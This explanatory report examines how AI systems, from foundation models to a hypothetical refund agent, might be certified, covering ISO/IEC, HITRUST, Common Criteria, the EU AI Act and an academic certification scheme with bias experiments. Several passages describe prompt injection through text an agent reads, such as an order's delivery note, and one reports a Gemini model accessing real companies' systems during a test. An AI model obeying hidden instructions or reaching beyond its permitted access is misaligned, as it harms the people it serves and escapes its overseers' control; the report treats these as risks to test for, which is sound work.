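Repeating every test of the model for every application would be wasteful, and most application builders could not do it. Under the 2024 draft, each scheme's owner should specify how far, and on what conditions, assessors may consider results from before the application for certification, including whether those results may come from the applicant or only from an independent body. ISO/IEC does not suggest which results to reuse, so what follows is a proposal for the refund agent.

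The software firm can reuse evidence about things that its own work does not change, such as how the developer gathered training data, protects the weights and announces new versions. It can also reuse some tests of the model's capabilities. If the model could not give useful help with making a chemical weapon even with its filters off, adding a system prompt about shoe returns will not give it that ability. A tool could change that conclusion, because an agent with open web search can find information that the model lacks. The refund agent has only a policy database and order records, so the test result should still apply.

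An earlier assessment can be reused only if its description of the system matches the new one. It must cover the same model version, accessed through the same route and with the same developer-run filters, and be recent enough that the developer is unlikely to have changed anything. If the developer tested with a filter that API customers do not get, the software firm cannot rely on the result.

Any property that depends on how the parts work together needs a new test. These properties include privacy between customers, the effect of the filters, every use of the tools, and refusals, since a system prompt can make a model more compliant than it was in the developer's tests. They also include resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the system will read. A shopper could put such an instruction in the delivery note of an order, and tests of the model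 alone would not include the software that passes the note to the model.

An agent can fail even when each of its parts has passed its own test. Suppose the model follows written policies faithfully and the search nearly always finds a relevant page. A shopper asks to return a sale item, but the retailer does not accept returns of sale items. The search finds the general returns page instead of the one on sales, the model follows it correctly, and the agent issues a refund the retailer does not owe. Only a test of the assembled agent, with the real policy database, would reveal the error.

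Bad results for the model are easier to reuse than good ones. If the developer's assessment found that the model gives in when a user repeats a request many times, the assessors know to try this on the refund agent, where the payment software or a filter may keep the weakness from causing harm. If the assessment found no such weakness, they should still try it, because the developer's testers were not using a system that could issue refunds. When a developer will not share its assessment, the certification body should treat the model as untested and either run the missing tests itself through the API or narrow what the certificate covers.

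## Arranging one set of requirements for different kinds of system

Once assessors know what is in the refund agent, they need to know which requirements apply to it. A limit on wrong payments suits the agent but not the language model inside it. A rule on how a developer gathers training data suits the model, but the software firm that built the agent cannot follow it. A scheme owner who wants one rulebook for both has to arrange the requirements so that each product has to meet only those that fit it. Schemes can do this in four main ways, and many combine them: a list of properties to choose from, a common core with add-on modules, a profile for each type of product, and levels of scrutiny that rise with risk.

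### A list of properties to choose from

The 2024 ISO/IEC draft works this way, with scheme owners choosing from its 25 properties. The drafters wanted a shared vocabulary in which each property has one name and one meaning, so that "robustness" would mean the same in a scheme for refund agents as in one for image generators. A property can stay on the list only if someone can state it as a requirement that an assessor can check, and "trustworthiness" and "suitability" may have trouble meeting that condition. An annex has a table with a row for each property and columns for its description, common controls, assessment methods and reference standards, but in June 2024 only the property names had been filled in.

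The weakness of this design is that two schemes can follow the same guidance and have no requirements in common. If one scheme owner picks accuracy and security while another picks fairness and transparency, a buyer can't compare their certificates. Even when both pick accuracy, they may measure different things. For the help-desk assistant, accuracy is the share of correct answers about returns, whereas for the refund agent it also includes paying the right sum to the right person. An owner can also leave out any characteristic on which its members' products perform badly.

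The list also has a gap for agents, because none of the 25 properties covers what a system is permitted to do. "Controllability" and "safety" come closest, but neither would lead an assessor to check, for example, whose accounts an agent can send refunds to.

### A core with modules

In a modular rulebook, every product must meet the core requirements, and a product with a stated feature must also meet a further set, or module, for that feature. For example, products with access to tools could have to meet requirements about permissions and spending limits. Buyers can then compare any two products on the core requirements and on any modules that apply to both.

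HITRUST's AI security certification is a useful example because it covers systems as different as language models, rule-based drug-dose calculators and simple predictive models such as linear regressions. The system must already be deployed. Companies that offer a model through an API can apply, as can companies that build applications on that model.

Three questions decide which requirements an applicant faces. The first is what type of model the system uses:

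| Type of model | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Rule-based | 27 |
| Predictive | The same 27, plus 9 |
| Generative | The same 36, plus 5 |

The other two questions are whether confidential or legally protected data was used in training, tuning or retrieval, and whether the model's design and weights are company secrets. For a generative system, answering yes to the data question adds three requirements, bringing the total to the maximum of 44.

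The software firm behind the refund agent would answer "generative" to the first question and no to the question about weights, because those belong to the model's developer. The data question is harder because the returns policy is public but the order-lookup tool puts customers' names and addresses into the prompt. HITRUST's question mentions retrieval but not tools, so an applicant who read it literally could answer no and have to meet 41 requirements. It would avoid three others, two of which are encryption and keeping data to a minimum. Customer records need both, so an assessor should insist on a yes.

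None of the questions is about whether the system can act. HITRUST does have requirements that are relevant to agents, including controlling changes to a model's tools and limiting a generative model's access to what it needs. But the help-desk assistant and the refund agent would face the same requirements if they handled the same data, even though only the refund agent can spend money. HITRUST's switches follow the type of model and the sensitivity of the data, which makes sense for security, but a scheme that covers agents needs a switch for tools.

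One of the base requirements obliges the company to identify AI-specific threats before it deploys a new model, at least every six months after that, and whenever a security incident occurs. This works for both a linear regression and the refund agent because it concerns the company's routines. It would be much harder to write a requirement about the system's behaviour that fitted both. The more kinds of product a core set of requirements has to cover, the more it will tend to resemble a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001.

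HITRUST also acknowledges that its certificate covers only security. It excludes fairness, consent to the use of personal data, and harm to individuals. Its list of 13 threats includes confabulation (also called hallucination), but it requires controls such as filters, logs and access limits, not a maximum error rate. A refund agent that resisted every attack could therefore be certified even if it misread the returns policy every day.

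The AI requirements are added to an ordinary HITRUST security assessment, which has 44 requirements in its smallest version and 182 in the next. HITRUST reasons that a secure model is little use on insecure computers. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on the underlying assessment.

Application builders can reuse some of their suppliers' assessment results, which HITRUST calls inheritance. Of the 44 AI requirements, a supplier can cover four completely and 21 in part. Restricting access to the model's weights, for example, is a natural requirement for the model's developer to cover. The application builder can inherit results only if the developer has its own HITRUST assessment that includes these requirements and takes part in the inheritance programme.

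Checking each module separately can miss a failure that requires two features, such as an agent making a payment because of an instruction hidden in a document. A modular scheme therefore needs some checks that are used only when two particular modules both apply.

### Profiles for each type of product

The Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, are the main international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. They provide a catalogue of security requirements, and a companion standard sets out a common evaluation method. A group of buyers, vendors or government agencies uses the catalogue to write a *protection profile* for one type of product. The profile states the threats, the assumptions about where people will use the product, and the requirements that follow. A vendor then writes a *security target*, which explains how its product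 meets the profile, and a laboratory checks whether it does.

A buyer can closely compare two firewalls that meet the same protection profile. A profile for customer-service agents that spend money could be just as specific. It could require the agent to check who is asking before it pays, and the payment software to enforce the spending limit. An ISO/IEC note raises a similar possibility, future criteria for "trustworthy AI systems" that would use protection profiles, but does not develop it.

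This precision applies only within one type of product. A firewall and a smart card may both hold Common Criteria certificates, but the certificates share little beyond the method. Somebody also has to write and maintain a profile for every type. That is manageable for smart cards, whose job changes little from year to year, but an agent can change type when its owner adds a tool. If the retailer let the refund agent order stock as well, a profile for customer service would no longer describe it.

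A profile can also leave out the main danger through its assumptions. Microsoft's Windows 2000 gained a Common Criteria certificate in 2002 against a profile that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. The certificate was accurate under those assumptions, but it gave little assurance about computers connected to the internet. A profile for refund agents would have the same flaw if it assumed honest shoppers.

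### Levels of scrutiny

Lists, modules and profiles determine what assessors examine, and levels determine how closely they examine it. Under the 2024 ISO/IEC draft, a scheme owner can vary the depth of evaluation with the risk and the likely effect of a failure. The Common Criteria have seven such levels. At the lowest, a laboratory checks the documents and runs some basic tests, while the highest requires a formal, mathematical treatment of the design.

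A certification scheme can put the most effort into assessing systems whose mistakes would do the most harm. For example, an agent with a refund limit of $20 might need a short review and a few hundred test conversations, while one with a $20,000 limit might need weeks of attacks by specialists.

The level makes the amount of checking comparable, but buyers may well read it as a grade for the product. A closely examined product can still be poor if the requirements were weak. Somebody also has to rate the risk before the assessment starts, and the applicant would usually prefer a low rating. A foundation model is especially hard to rate because its risk depends on what its customers build.

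### How the EU AI Act separates models from systems

The EU's lawmakers faced the same difficulty. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for AI systems, from banned practices down to systems with minimal or no risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal relied on levels of risk alone. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council then added a chapter on general-purpose models, which the Act regulates by capability instead.

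High-risk systems must go through conformity assessment. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its use is on a list of sensitive ones, such as sorting CVs, marking exams or scoring people for credit. For most uses on the list, Article 43 of the Act lets the provider carry out the assessment itself, which results in a declaration rather than a certificate. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, a webinar for BSI, said that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system would need a third-party assessment, which overstates the law. Their claim is more accurate for regulated products such as medical devices, where the outside body that checks the product will also check the AI requirements.

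General-purpose models undergo no conformity assessment and receive no certificate. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for such models, and it points providers to a voluntary Code of Practice instead.

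If the software firm started selling the refund agent to shops in the EU, the model's developer would have the duties of a model provider. The software firm would be the provider of an AI system, unless it altered the model heavily enough to take on a model provider's duties as well. Paying refunds is not on the high-risk list, so the agent would need no conformity assessment, and the firm's main duty under the Act would be to make sure shoppers knew they were dealing with AI. If the agent also offered credit and scored shoppers' ability to repay, it would become high-risk.

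The Act's classification therefore depends on what a system is for, not on whether it can act. Being able to refund $20,000 without approval does not make an agent high-risk. A voluntary certificate could fill this gap, since the rules for high-risk systems don't apply to such an agent and the rules for models don't cover mistaken refunds.

More serious cases involving agents have also raised doubts about the law's reach. In September 2026 Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported that legal experts were questioning how far regulators' powers extend when models get out of controlled tests.

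The dates changed in 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
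| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties; enforcement of the model providers' duties begins |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI content for some generators already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

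### EN 18286 and the presumption of conformity

Late standards were one reason for the delay. The AI Act states its requirements in broad terms and leaves the technical detail to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gains a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only to standards published in the EU's Official Journal, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* points out.

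EN 18286, on quality management for providers of AI systems, is the first to reach that stage. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) prematurely stated in July that the standard gave a presumption of conformity, nearly three months before the citation.

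The presumption now applies, but only to the Act's requirement for a quality management system. It does not cover the accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity of any product, and CEN and CENELEC are still working on the standards for those.

Even so, EN 18286 covers individual products in more detail than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Naderi and colleagues divide EN 18286 into an organisational layer, which overlaps heavily with ISO/IEC 42001, and a layer that covers each AI system's design, testing, documentation and incidents after release. The standard also defines quality as meeting legal requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas an ordinary quality standard starts from what customers want.

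### Whether to have a single standard at all

ISO/IEC argues for fewer schemes mainly on grounds of cost. In 2024 it wanted scheme owners to check existing schemes before starting new ones, because overlapping certificates confuse users and can keep smaller suppliers out of the market. A shared framework also makes it easier to reuse evidence. HITRUST estimates that a health company can inherit up to 85% of the requirements in a HITRUST assessment from a certified cloud provider. However, HITRUST sells the framework, and its estimate covers ordinary IT security requirements, which are easier to inherit than the AI requirements.

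The other familiar argument is comparability, which the ISO/IEC draft treats as a basic principle. It matters less across unlike products than between similar ones. Nobody needs to choose between a linear regression and a refund agent, but a retailer does need to compare two refund agents and to know whether each one's model has passed any assessment.

HITRUST also argues that assurance about a model means little unless someone examines the software and services around it. Two separate standards could easily leave a gap between these layers. A model standard might not require resistance to malicious instructions, on the assumption that application builders will filter them out, while an application standard might not require filtering, on the assumption that the model will resist them. Both products could then pass, and the refund agent would have no protection. A single standard can make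 someone responsible for stopping these instructions, which seems the best reason to have one.

The case against starts with irrelevant checks. HITRUST calls a "one size fits all" approach "inherently suboptimal". Naderi and colleagues tried out the problem on EN 18286. They went through the standard clause by clause to see how much of it would work for a provider whose systems are not high-risk, such as the refund agent's software firm:

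| Result | Share of clauses |
|---|---|
| An auditor could assess them as written | About 47% |
| They would need reinterpretation | About 37% |
| They would lose their content | About 16% |

The clauses on compliance strategy, technical documentation and monitoring after sale are among those that lose their content. BSI staff write that the certified "quality" would collapse "toward an empty statement" unless the provider declares what it is measuring itself against. This is their own estimate, and other auditors might count differently, but it shows how a standard that works for one group can become vague when another group borrows it.

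EU lawmakers faced a related problem with regulated products, where the AI Act can duplicate sector rules. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where a sector's own law protects people at least as well. This is in effect a module in reverse, because the general rule applies until an equally strict sector rule replaces it.

The objection with the most evidence is that standards are revised too slowly. The Commission asked for its AI standards in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then the extended one in August 2025, and only one standard had reached the Official Journal by October 2026. The European Union cites the delay as one reason compliance has been more burdensome than expected. HITRUST also considers regulatory standards in general too slow for the threats they address.

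A single standard also gives its drafters a lot of influence, and outsiders may find it hard to see how they use that influence. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that this is a current concern in Europe.

Most of these objections apply to a single undivided text. In a modular standard, the owner could revise the module on tools every few months and leave the core alone for years, and the refund agent's builder would not have to answer questions about training data. So the most promising arrangement is a core with modules, plus levels to set the depth of testing. If hundreds of similar refund agents came on the market, the owner could write a profile for them by specifying which modules apply and setting the pass marks.

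### A matrix for three products

The matrix below applies this arrangement to the language model, the refund agent and one new product. Suppose the software firm also sells the retailer a page writer, which uses the same model to create product pages with text and pictures. The page writer is an artifact-generating application, meaning that people keep and use its output after the conversation ends. The retailer's staff check each page before publishing it.

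| Requirement | Applies when | Language model | Page writer | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core: exact description | Always | Weights, built-in filters, access route | Model version, prompts, page templates | Model version, prompt, tools and limits |
| Core: stated uses and exclusions | Always | Permitted and forbidden uses | Pages for one shop | Returns, and refunds up to $200 |
| Core: limits on failure | Always | Set for selected tasks and misuses | False claims about products | Wrong payments |
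| Core: security | Always | Protection of the weights | Access to prompts and templates | Access to the prompt, policy and payment software |
| Core: changes and incidents | Always | Notice to customers of new versions | Record of changes and complaints | The same, with a log of every payment |
| Module: general capabilities | Others can build on the product | On | Off | Off |
| Module: outside model | Another company supplies the model | Off | On | On |
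| Module: lasting output | The product delivers files for people to keep | Off | On | Off |
| Module: retrieval | The product searches documents | Off | On | On |
| Module: personal data | The product reads customers' records | Off | Off | On |
| Module: tools that act | The product can change something outside the conversation | Off | Off | On |
| Combined check: hidden instructions | Retrieval and tools that act are both on | Off | Off | On |

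The five core requirements have the same headings for all three products, but their content differs considerably. The heading "Limits on failure" means little on its own, so the standard has to state what counts as a failure for each kind of product and how assessors measure it.

The module on outside models connects the layers by requiring the software firm to provide the model's own certificate or assessment and to show which of the model's known weaknesses its product guards against. The module on lasting output covers things that matter little in a chat, such as whether the retailer has the right to use a picture. In the EU, it would also cover the labels and machine-readable marks that the AI Act requires on AI-generated images.

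Whether a module applies should depend on a fact that an assessor can check, such as whether the product holds a password for the payment system. Labels like "agentic" leave too much room for argument. When the answer is unclear, the module should apply. Under a similar HITRUST rule, an applicant whose product combines several models answers the questions on data and secrecy for the most demanding model.

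Switches based on features also work better for products that change. If the retailer lets the page writer publish its own pages, that turns on the tools module and, because the page writer already searches documents, the check for hidden instructions. Assessors can apply both without first deciding whether the page writer has become an agent.

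## Applying one certification model to three applications

A list of requirements specifies what assessors should check but not how to gather the evidence, and a method that works for a language model may not suit an agent. In *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2026) propose one procedure for every kind of application and try it on three.

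Ordinary certification sets the expected result before the test begins. A language model can give several good answers to the same request, so the Milan scheme starts from a set of acceptable behaviours and specifies what to check after each one. For example, if a shopper tells the refund agent that a lamp arrived broken, the agent could be right either to pay a refund or to pass the case to a clerk. After a refund, the tester should check the amount and the account; after a handover, the tester should check that the clerk received the order details.

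The scheme's forerunner covered machine learning in general. Bena (2023), in *New Paper Accepted*, described it as evaluating a product along separate "dimensions", such as its training data.

### Three types of application and four kinds of evidence

Bena and colleagues sort applications by the role of the language model. A *standalone* application is a general model that people use directly, such as Claude or Gemini. Chatbots count too, so the help-desk assistant belongs here, although including them blurs the line between a model and a system.

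An *artifact generator* writes something that other software then uses, such as program code. The page writer comes closest, because the shop's website displays its pages, but the Milan group expects an artifact generator to have had extra training on task-specific data, and the page writer is guided only by prompts.

In a *decision-making* application, the model receives a description of a situation and some options, and picks the best option. The refund agent fits this type loosely, because it makes a series of choices and carries them out through tools.

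Evidence about any of these products can come from four dimensions. Pre-training is initial training on very broad data. Adaptation fits the model to its task through further training or prompts. Inference is running the model, which assessors study by comparing prompts with outputs. The artifact is the finished text, file or decision, including its effects when somebody uses it.

| Dimension | Standalone | Artifact generator | Decision-making |
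|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | If information is available | If information is available | If information is available |
| Adaptation | Assessed together with inference | The task-specific data and how the developer used it | Assessed together with inference |
| Inference | Prompts, examples and outputs | Prompts and outputs | Prompts, examples and outputs |
| Artifact | The output that a person reads | The file and its effect on the software that uses it | The decision and its effect when applied |

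Two of the columns merge adaptation and inference because prompting is their only form of adaptation, and the model receives the prompt together with the question.

The pre-training row will often be empty, since developers of commercial models disclose little about their training. Bena and colleagues let assessors leave out a dimension they cannot examine, or judge it from the available documents. Without this rule, the refund agent could never qualify. But a developer that opens its records faces checks that a secretive competitor avoids, and both can receive a certificate for the same property. The certificate should at least list the dimensions that nobody examined.

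### A map of acceptable behaviours

For each product and property, a certification authority draws a map of the checks. An accredited laboratory carries them out, and the authority signs the certificate.

Formally, the *certification model* is a pair (*p*, *B*), where *p* is a short label such as "robustness" and *B* is the map. Unlike the properties in the 2024 ISO/IEC draft, the label has no fixed meaning, so the property is whatever the map tests. Under the Milan scheme, two products could both be certified for robustness without undergoing any of the same checks.

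The map is a *hypergraph*, a graph in which one arrow can join several points to several others, so the authority can show that one check has to wait for two earlier ones. Most of the points, called nodes, are *verification steps*, each specifying a part of the application and a way to examine it. When several arrows leave a step, a *guard* determines which to follow based on the evidence the laboratory has just found. Other nodes combine the evidence for each dimension, and a final node gives the overall result. An application needs at least one complete path of successful checks to the final node.

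The group's own example is certifying the robustness of an application that writes deployment files, which tell a cloud platform how to run a service. In one step, the laboratory inspects the sources of the training data. It then checks either for data augmentation (adding altered copies of the data) or for training that moved from easy examples to hard ones, depending on whether the sources are mostly templates.

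In another step, the application has to write a file for a service that must stay available even if part of it fails. If the file runs a fixed number of copies of the service, the laboratory checks that it routes traffic among them, monitors their health and restarts any that stop. If the file uses an elastic load balancer, which adds and removes copies as demand changes, the laboratory checks that the file sets a minimum and maximum number of copies.

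In the worked example, the file specified 11 copies, a component to route traffic, a health check every ten seconds and an instruction to always restart. An attempt to bypass the model's safeguards failed. A step on response time ended in an error, and the load-balancer check did not run because there was no load balancer. The application still received its certificate because the remaining steps formed a complete path.

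The same map has a second route to the final node that requires only pre-training and adaptation. An application could be certified as robust through this route without having any of its outputs tested, which would be far too lenient for the refund agent. Alternative routes make sense for design choices, such as fixed copies or a load balancer, but not for conditions that a product has to withstand. The refund agent will deal with both honest shoppers and cheats, so its map should require both checks.

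### The six steps of the process

1. **Initialisation.** The laboratory copies the map and gives each verification step an empty slot for evidence.
2. **Source selection.** It chooses a starting step that it has not yet visited.
3. **Depth-first visit.** It carries out the step, records the evidence and follows the arrow that the guard selects, going as far as it can along one route before trying another. If an arrow depends on several steps, the laboratory must complete them all before following it. It records errors separately so that somebody can fix them.
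4. **Pruning.** It removes the steps that failed or never ran, along with any others that only made sense as part of the same route.
5. **Aggregation.** It looks for complete paths in what remains. If there are none, the certification fails.
6. **Award.** The authority signs a certificate containing the original map and the part that the laboratory verified.

The certificate contains both versions, so a reader can see which checks were dropped. The application's outputs vary, so a second run may verify a different part of the map, but it cannot verify anything outside the original map.

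Most of the work comes before certification begins, when someone has to anticipate every acceptable behaviour and draw it in a diagram by hand. A sound product could fail because it gives a good response that nobody foresaw and the diagram therefore omits. Bena and colleagues acknowledge that the manual work is a heavy burden and the scheme is not yet very practical. They plan to develop templates and partly automate the drafting, with people still involved.

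### The order-bias experiment

The group tested the scheme on an application that checks the security of cloud systems. The application has three modules, one of each type, and each was a candidate for certification on a different property.

The decision-making module recommends *probes*, tools that each inspect one aspect of a cloud system, such as whether stored data is encrypted. The group tested the module for resilience to order bias, meaning that its recommendations should not depend on the order of the probes in the prompt. They gave a model between 10 and 100 probes and asked for the 3, 6, 10 or 15 most relevant, then shuffled the list and asked again. Every prompt told the model not to let the order affect its judgment.

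If *A* and *B* are the two sets of recommendations and *m* is the number of probes in each, then

bias = 1 − (number of probes in both *A* and *B*) / *m*

Suppose a model first picks the probes for unused access keys, unencrypted storage and public addresses. After the shuffle it picks unencrypted storage, public addresses and old passwords. Two of the three picks match, so the bias is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The bias ranges from 0 for identical picks to 1 for picks with nothing in common.

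These scores need a baseline, because even random selections overlap sometimes. Two random selections of *m* probes from a list of *n* have an average bias of 1 − *m*/*n*, or 0.7 for 3 probes from 10. The last row of the table gives the average of this figure over the combinations of *n* and *m* that the group tested.

| Model | Average bias | Lists of 10 or 25 | Lists of 50 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
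| Gemma 3 27B | 0.524 | 0.298 | 0.637 |
| Mistral 123B | 0.640 | 0.393 | 0.764 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.661 | 0.362 | 0.810 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.761 | 0.586 | 0.848 |
| Random selection | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

DeepSeek-R1's recommendations were barely more consistent than random ones. The smallest model, Gemma, did best. Bena and colleagues observe that bias grows with the length of the list. This is partly arithmetic, since random selection shows the same trend, but Gemma's bias more than doubled on the longer lists while random selection's rose by about two fifths.

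Some prompts included a sample answer whose picks all came from the top or bottom of a list, which might have taught the model to do the same. The misleading examples raised average bias by only 0.03 for Llama and 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1, although the group describes the effect of the examples as high for both models.

The experiment also does not separate the effect of order from ordinary variation between runs. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) describes a way to control for this by repeating identical lists as well as shuffled ones. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the answer options in a law-school admission test changed 25–30% of small models' answers. These changes helped about as often as they hurt, which suggests randomness rather than a preference for certain positions. Shuffling changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of frontier models' answers.

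The task probably made the scores worse. All 100 probes were suitable for cloud systems, so the model often had little reason to prefer one to another. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found that list order matters most when a model has little reason to prefer one option. When two tools had identical descriptions, GPT-5.4-nano chose the first in the list 72 percentage points more often than the second. When only one tool covered the region or language that the task needed, order made no difference.

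The order of options still affects newer models. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, offered five models pairs of tools for placing an order that differed only in name, and every model chose the first tool at least 92% of the time. In a separate test, the models were asked to copy another person in on an email, and only one of the two tools could do that. All five models chose it, even when it came second. Order also matters much less in exam questions with one right answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving that answer between options A and D changed GPT-5.2's score by an average of 4.4 points in English.

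The refund agent can send money to the original card or to a gift-card account. If a shopper doesn't say which, the agent's choice could depend on the order of the two options in the tool's description, so an assessor should test that case with the options in both orders.

### Readable explanations and secure files

The standalone module explains probe results to non-experts, and the property tested was readability. The group took one successful and one unsuccessful result from each of ten probes and had gpt-oss 20B explain each result five times. They scored the explanations with two established formulas instead of another language model, which would itself have needed assessing. The Flesch-Kincaid formula uses the length of words and sentences, and the Dale-Chall formula compares the words with a list of familiar ones. The limits for the scores corresponded to the reading level of a final-year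 high school student.

At least one of the five explanations of each result had to be readable. The module failed this requirement at all four levels of prompt detail. Its sentences were simple enough, with average Flesch-Kincaid grades between 9.7 and 11.2 against a limit of 12, but its average Dale-Chall scores, between 11.4 and 12.2, exceeded the limit of 8.99. Dale-Chall penalizes unfamiliar words, and some are hard to avoid when writing about cloud security, so a test with real readers would be a useful check on the formula.

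The artifact generator writes the deployment file for a probe, and its property was security. A secure file had to restrict the program's system privileges, its access to files and the user account it runs under. Running the program in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the system, was optional. The group asked each of two coding models for ten files at each level of prompt detail:

| Prompt detail | Secure files from CodeLlama 70B | Secure files from Qwen3-Coder 30B |
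|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Medium-low | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Medium-high | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| High | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

CodeLlama passed at both middle levels because one secure file in ten was enough to pass. This rule is reasonable if an engineer generates ten files, checks them all and uses the best, but it would make no sense for the refund agent, which pays the shopper on its first try. CodeLlama's results also depended on how detailed the prompt was.

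### Using the scheme in a common standard

The experiments show that one procedure can handle a chatbot's explanations, a generated file and a decision. They do not show that the resulting certificates would be comparable, because each module was assessed for a different property. The group also did not try to certify any module on all four dimensions together. The evidence on order bias came from adaptation and inference, and the evidence on readability and security came from the artifacts.

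The scheme also leaves pass marks to whoever runs it. Bena and colleagues expect the authority to set a maximum for order bias but do not suggest a figure. They also allow a threshold of zero, which in their convention means no limit. Under that threshold, the Mistral application could be certified as resilient to order bias with a score of 0.640. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues propose a more informative kind of certificate in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*. It gives high-confidence bounds on how likely a model is to respond without bias to a defined range of prompts.

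All the models were open, dated from 2024 and 2025, and had 20 to 123 billion parameters. The group ran them on its own server. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current products.

In a standard with a core and modules, the scheme would be most useful for writing each module's test plan. The scheme owner could draw one map for tools that act, fill in the pass marks and compulsory checks, and use it for every agent. Applicants would then have no say in which routes led to a certificate.

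## Setting requirements for the foundation model

An assessor can list acceptable behaviours for the refund agent because its purpose is known. The language model inside it has no single purpose, and its developer will never hear about most of its uses. Requirements on the model's behaviour can instead cover whether it could help someone cause serious harm, whether its safeguards hold, how it behaves under pressure, and how often it makes things up. An assessor checks these by running the model.

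Requirements on the developer's conduct cover how it protects the weights, who decides on a release and what happens after an incident. The evidence comes from records, interviews and inspections. A certificate should report these findings separately from the model's test results, since a careless developer can release a model that passes every test and then have its weights stolen.

### The EU's Code of Practice

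*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to an agreed list of requirements for foundation models. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced capabilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the chapter to four duties in the AI Act: to evaluate these models, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

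The drafters state in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they expected about 5 to 15 providers to have these duties. They also warned that the Act's threshold, which is based on training compute, could soon cover hundreds of models.

Every provider that follows the chapter must assess four risks:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making such weapons much easier to develop or use, or more damaging |
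| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

Providers must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to privacy or public mental health. For each risk, the provider writes scenarios, evaluates the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The evaluations must be sound and reproducible, and must help predict how the model behaves outside the test. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could, which can mean giving it tools or extra training. The chapter also requires independent external evaluators, with some exceptions.

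The provider then compares the results with *risk tiers*, levels of capability that it has defined itself. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The provider adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something or someone later gets round a safeguard. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until it has added safeguards and reassessed the risk as acceptable.

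Before launching a model, the provider sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report. It contains the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a justification for the launch. For its most capable models, the provider normally updates the report at least every six months.

Signing the Code is not certification, because no independent body states that a model meets the requirements. According to the European Commission, providers that sign "signal their intent to adhere", and the Commission then monitors whether they do. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Samwald and colleagues add that even adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office supervises providers as a regulator and sent its first formal requests for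 information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The Code would also need changes before anyone could certify against it, because each provider sets its own tiers. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, finds in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that biological evaluations are hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes a public taxonomy that would show providers' choices, including what they count as safe and when they stop testing. This would help a regulator, but a certification scheme must also set the tiers itself.

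### Requirements on the model's behaviour

The table below lists a proposed, testable requirement for each of the Code's main risks and for three other properties. The scheme owner would fill in the limits.

| Property | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical capability | With the model's help, novices do not exceed the results of novices using ordinary internet search by more than a set margin | A controlled trial on harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon |
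| Cyber capability | The model cannot find and exploit unknown flaws in a set list of well-protected systems without human help | Attempts on isolated copies of those systems, with full tools and no safeguards |
| Loss of control | The model stays within its permissions and does not interfere with monitoring or shutdown | Full records of simulated tasks, some with a chance to misbehave unseen |
| Manipulation | The model moves people towards a false belief no more than a human-written text does | A controlled trial with volunteers, who learn the truth afterwards |
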